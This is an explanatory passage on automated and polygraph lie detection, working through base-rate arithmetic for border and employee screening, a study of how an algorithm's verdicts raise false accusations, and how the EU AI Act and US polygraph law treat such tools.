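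Lying in a job interview is also hard to define. A candidate who says she "led" a project may have shared the work with colleagues, and one who calls the job his first choice may have told other companies the same thing. Interviewers expect candidates to present themselves favourably, and honest and dishonest candidates both rehearse. An employer can check a candidate's degree or past job with the university or former employer.

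## What a lie-detection score can justify, and what the law allows

An officer can't work out from a tool's sensitivity alone what share of the people it flags are lying. That share also depends on the base rate, the share of people in the group who are lying, so it can be tiny even when sensitivity is high.

### From a score to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged person is lying:

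probability = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all people who are both lying and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share who are truthful but flagged.

Suppose one million travellers cross a border, 100 of them lie about a serious matter, and a tool is right 75% of the time on both lies and truths. That is roughly the accuracy the developers of iBorderCtrl's software reported for people it had not been trained on. The tool flags 75 of the 100 liars, but also a quarter of the 999,900 truthful travellers, or 249,975 people. Only 75 of the 250,050 flagged travellers, about 0.03%, are lying.

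The flag does carry some information. One traveller in 10,000 was lying to begin with, compared with about one in 3,300 of those flagged. The calculation is easier to follow in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

A flag from this tool multiplies the odds that someone is lying by 0.75 / 0.25, or 3, whoever is being tested. In police interviews where half the suspects lie, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1. Of 100 liars and 100 truth tellers, the tool flags 75 liars and 25 truth tellers, so 75% of flagged suspects are lying.

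But police seldom know that half their suspects are lying. If one of ten shop workers took money from a till and all ten deny it, the odds that any one of them is lying are 1 to 9, and a flag that triples those odds raises the probability of lying only to 25%. Less accurate tools have smaller multipliers. The multiplier is 1.5 for a tool that is right 60% of the time on both lies and truths, which is about what DecepGPT averaged overall on new collections. For the human judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, it is about 1.2, which would raise a 50% probability of lying to 55%.

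The same arithmetic limits how much a favourable score can help a suspect. If other evidence makes it 95% likely that he is lying, and the 75% tool rates him truthful, the probability should fall only to about 86%. That assumes the score is independent of the other evidence. A detective who already distrusts a suspect because he seems nervous, for example, learns less from software that measures the same nervousness.

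### Moving the threshold

The table shows four thresholds for the million travellers, from most lenient to strictest. It again assumes bell curves with equal spread, so 75% accuracy corresponds to a d of about 1.35.

| Truthful travellers flagged | Liars caught, out of 100 | Truthful travellers flagged for each liar caught |
|---|---|---|
| 616,000 | 95 | 6,500 |
| 249,975 | 75 | 3,333 |
| 9,999 | 16 | 610 |
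| 1,000 | 4 | 245 |

Even the strictest of these thresholds flags 245 truthful people for every liar it catches, and it misses 96 of the 100 liars. For the tool to catch 75 liars and for half of the flagged travellers to be lying, it could wrongly flag only 75 of the 999,900 truthful people, which is a specificity of 99.99%.

The National Research Council made this calculation for the polygraph, which records reactions such as breathing, blood pressure and sweating, in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The council measured accuracy on an index where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The hypothetical border tool would score about 0.83 on this index. The council assumed a score of 0.90 for the polygraph, which it thought was higher than real tests could achieve.

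Suppose that 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators, and examiners set the threshold to catch 16 of them. At that accuracy, they would also fail about 1,600 of the 9,980 loyal employees, or 100 for each violator caught. If only one employee in 1,000 were a violator, they would fail about 200 loyal employees for each violator caught. The council varied accuracy, threshold and base rate in turn and found that the base rate mattered most by far.

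The council also compared criminal investigations with employee screening, using a less accurate test with an index of 0.80 that caught half of the liars. If half the suspects in a criminal investigation were guilty, someone who failed the test would have an 81% chance of being deceptive. In a workforce with one violator per 1,000 people, that chance would be 0.4%. The council concluded that polygraph tests had some value when examiners asked about a specific incident and the person had no training in beating the test. But it warned against treating success in criminal investigations as a reason to screen employees.

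American agencies seemed to prefer thresholds that few people failed. The Defense Department reported that about 3% of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations produced a significant reaction or substantive information. The council reasoned that most serious violators would pass at such thresholds. It thought Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, would probably have passed three tests during that time without trying to beat them.

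The council therefore worried about officials who believed that passing a polygraph "cleared" somebody. With the border tool at its original threshold, one unflagged traveller in 30,000 is lying, compared with one in 10,000 before the test. Nearly all unflagged travellers are honest, mainly because nearly all travellers are. An agency that relaxed its other checks on unflagged travellers could easily lose more than it gained from the tool.

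### Using a weak tool to choose whom to question

Defenders of weak tools can argue that a score only helps officers decide whom to question and doesn't convict anyone. This is reasonable, because officers can't question everyone and need some way to choose.

Suppose officers have time to question about 10,000 of the million travellers. If they choose at random, they will question one of the 100 liars on average, compared with 16 if they use the tool with the third threshold in the table. The tool leads them to 16 times as many liars, even though more than 99.8% of its flags are wrong. This benefit shrinks quickly as accuracy falls. A tool that is right 60% of the time at its middle threshold would lead them to about three liars, and one that is right 55% of the time to about two. These figures assume that the bell curves hold for extreme scores, which few studies have enough people to check.

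The questioning also takes time. Follow-up screening in the American SPOT programme took about 13 minutes per person. At that rate, questioning 10,000 people takes about 2,170 hours, or about 130 hours for each of the 16 liars. With the original threshold, officers would need more than 54,000 hours, or about 720 for each of 75 liars.

An officer who questions a liar won't necessarily recognise the lie. If officers judged the 10,000 travellers by manner and were right 95% of the time, far better than people manage in experiments, they would correctly accuse about 16 liars and wrongly accuse about 500 honest travellers. Follow-up works when it can produce new evidence, such as a forged passport or drugs in a suitcase. It works poorly if it adds only another opinion about whether the traveller seems honest, especially since the officer may be reacting to the same behaviour as the software.

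Doctors use cheap tests in this way. As the National Research Council explains, mammograms flag many women who don't have cancer, and doctors then use biopsies to find out which of the flagged women do. The council knew of no second test for spies that was more accurate than the polygraph, so the only follow-up was detailed and expensive investigation. Agencies could reduce that expense by setting a threshold that few people fail, but then they would miss most of the spies.

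Investigations can also harm the people under suspicion. The council quotes an FBI review which found that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years, with a "devastating effect on morale". Extra questions at an airport do much less harm, but the same people may face them repeatedly. An autistic traveller whose ordinary manner produces a high score could be questioned on every trip.

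The council accepted a limited version of the argument. It said that agencies which use polygraphs in screening should combine the results with other information and treat them only as a reason to investigate further. It found no study that had measured whether the polygraph added anything to background checks and other existing methods. The same question applies to a camera at a border, where officers already choose people using travel documents and intelligence. The tool has to do better than that method, not just better than random selection.

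Screening might also deter wrongdoing or prompt confessions. Security officials told the council that polygraphs revealed more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. People's belief in the machine could explain this, as in the jail study of voice stress analysis. The council found little evidence about what makes screening a deterrent.

### How a score affects the people who see it

The argument for using scores to direct questioning assumes that officers will treat a flag as a weak hint. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to such advice, using an algorithm that judges written text. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and offered a £2 bonus for a convincing lie. They trained a language model on the statements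 that passed a quality check. The model correctly classified 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths, or 67% overall.

Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They knew that half the statements were lies, that they would earn £0.50 for a correct answer, and that an accusation could cost the writer money. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 510. One group had no algorithm, and another always saw its verdict. People in the other two groups could pay £0.05 for the verdict, but in one of these groups the researchers withheld it and refunded the fee.

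Without the algorithm, people accused only 19% of the writers, compared with 30% in the group that always saw its verdict. That group accused 40% of the writers the algorithm classified as liars and 13% of those it classified as truthful, so they followed the verdict more readily when doing so didn't require an accusation.

People who chose to buy the verdict relied on it much more. About 31% of the group did so, and they accused 85% of the writers whom the algorithm classified as liars. This high rate seems to come more from seeing the verdict than from suspicious people being more likely to buy it. The group that never received the verdict gives some evidence for this, because people who had asked for it accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% among those who hadn't asked, and the difference was not statistically significant.

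Both groups with access to the algorithm made more accusations, but false accusations rose substantially only in the group that could buy its verdict. Based on the published percentages, the group without the algorithm made about 40 correct accusations and 58 false ones. The group that always saw the verdict made about 94 correct accusations and 61 false ones, a clear improvement. The group that could buy the verdict made about 83 correct accusations and 79 false ones. Advanced Science News' *AI lie detectors lead people to make more false accusations, study finds* therefore describes the group that could buy the verdict better than the group that always saw it.

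The results depend on half the statements being lies. A flag from the algorithm multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie by about 1.7, so if only one statement in 100 were a lie, fewer than 2% of the flagged statements would be lies. If someone then accused 85% of the flagged writers, nearly all of the accusations would be wrong. Von Schenk and colleagues didn't test whether people take the base rate into account, and a border guard who sees a score on a screen may not know the base rate.

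The results also don't show how trained officers would react to a score based on a face. The participants were online volunteers who never met the writers, and little money was at stake. Officers might discount a tool after seeing it fail repeatedly, or they might follow it because they would be blamed if they overrode it and a flagged traveller turned out to be dangerous. To test this, researchers would need to give similar officers real scores, false scores or no scores, and compare their decisions.

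### European law

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that police or migration authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk, rather than banning them. Developers and users of these systems have extra duties, including managing risks, keeping technical documentation, providing for human oversight and ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy, though the Act sets no minimum figure.

In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, similar tools include voice stress analysis, eye-tracking, pupil measurement, and software that interprets microexpressions, body language or speech. On that reading, all the main kinds of automated tool described in the previous section would be high-risk when police or border authorities use them. The Act doesn't cover a checklist that officers apply by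 eye, like SPOT's, because it isn't an AI system.

Calling a lie-detection score advisory doesn't take it out of the AI Act's high-risk category. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for the Act, gives the example of software that provides a border guard with a "supplementary credibility indicator" during an interview. The software is high-risk even though the guard conducts the interview. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, such as transcribing an interview or cleaning up a recording. According to the site, risk scores that send particular travellers for further checks don't qualify, because they influence how the authorities assess those people. The site's *Law Enforcement* page likewise gives no exemption to software that analyses a suspect's microexpressions or pupils during an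 interrogation.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 60* explains the high-risk classification by saying that migrants and asylum seekers are often vulnerable and depend on what the authorities decide, which makes accuracy, transparency and freedom from discrimination especially important. The recital on policing adds that systems must be reliable to keep public trust and give people effective redress. Both recitals apply only where other EU or national law already permits the use, so classifying a lie detector as high-risk does not itself authorize its use.

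The Act is stricter at work and in education, where since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or posture, except for medical or safety reasons. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to recruitment and probation. The ban doesn't cover a call centre that analyses its customers' voices, or software that infers emotion only from written text.

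Whether this ban covers lie detection in a job interview depends on how the software works. A system that looks for fear and treats it as a sign of lying clearly infers an emotion. One that labels a face "deceptive" without first inferring an emotion is harder to classify, since lying isn't an emotion. The law firm Freshfields reports that the European Commission reads the ban as also covering inferences about intentions, which could well include an intention to deceive. However, the Commission's 2026 draft says that polygraphs have a different purpose from emotion recognition, though it accepts that one system may serve both purposes. If such a tool fell outside the ban, its use in recruitment would still generally be high-risk.

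An employer in the EU therefore may not use software to infer whether a job applicant is afraid, while a border authority may be able to use similar software on an asylum seeker, who is usually less free to walk away. *AI Omnibus deal* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the law still permits "rights-abusive emotion recognition against people on the move". The Commission's own draft gives this objection some support by citing serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, which is unreliable and generalises poorly. Those faults remain at a border. A defender of the Act could reply that states have stronger reasons to screen travellers than employers have to screen applicants, but that would only justify using tools that work.

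The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their developers substantially modify them, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A police force could therefore buy a lie detector in November 2027 and use it for more than two years before the duties applied to it.

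Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the reasons for the delay. Technical standards and guidance were late, and some countries hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Business groups said companies couldn't comply without the standards, and the Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. EDRi argues that delaying safeguards also delays accountability, because agencies can keep deploying harmful systems in policing and migration. Without standards, it is hard for a company to prove that it complies, but it can still test a lie detector on new people and publish the results.

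### American law

American courts have long been sceptical of the polygraph. The National Research Council recounts that in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a military rule excluding polygraph evidence, because scientists disagreed substantially about whether the test was valid. Yet courts also tell jurors to weigh a witness's demeanour, even though the evidence that demeanour reveals lying is weaker than the evidence for the polygraph.

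The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, the main federal limit on employers, forbids most private employers to require or request a lie-detector test from employees or job applicants, or to punish them for refusing one. It doesn't apply to federal, state or local governments as employers, so it would not stop a police department from testing recruits. It also doesn't regulate the tests that police give suspects or border officers give travellers.

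The Act makes a few exceptions for private employers. They may, for example, ask an employee they reasonably suspect of a theft to take a polygraph test, and some security firms and drug companies may test certain applicants. These exceptions cover only polygraphs, which the Act defines as instruments that record changes in the heart and circulation, breathing and the skin's electrical activity.

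The ban itself is broader, because the Act's definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and any "similar device" used to give an opinion about whether a person is honest. The definition doesn't mention cameras or software. But a program that films an applicant's face and produces an honesty score has the same purpose as the listed devices, which is a good argument for including it. If the Act covers such a program, an employer couldn't use it even to investigate a theft, because it isn't a polygraph.

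An employer could argue that the program only scores an interview. The Labor Department's regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests from the definition of a lie detector, even when a machine scores them. That argument is stronger for software that analyses only what an applicant says than for software that measures the face or eyes. The Act is also harder to apply to the suitability and personality scores that most video-interview companies have sold, since an opinion that someone would make a good salesman isn't an opinion about their honesty. An "integrity" score based on the same recording would come much closer to what the Act forbids.
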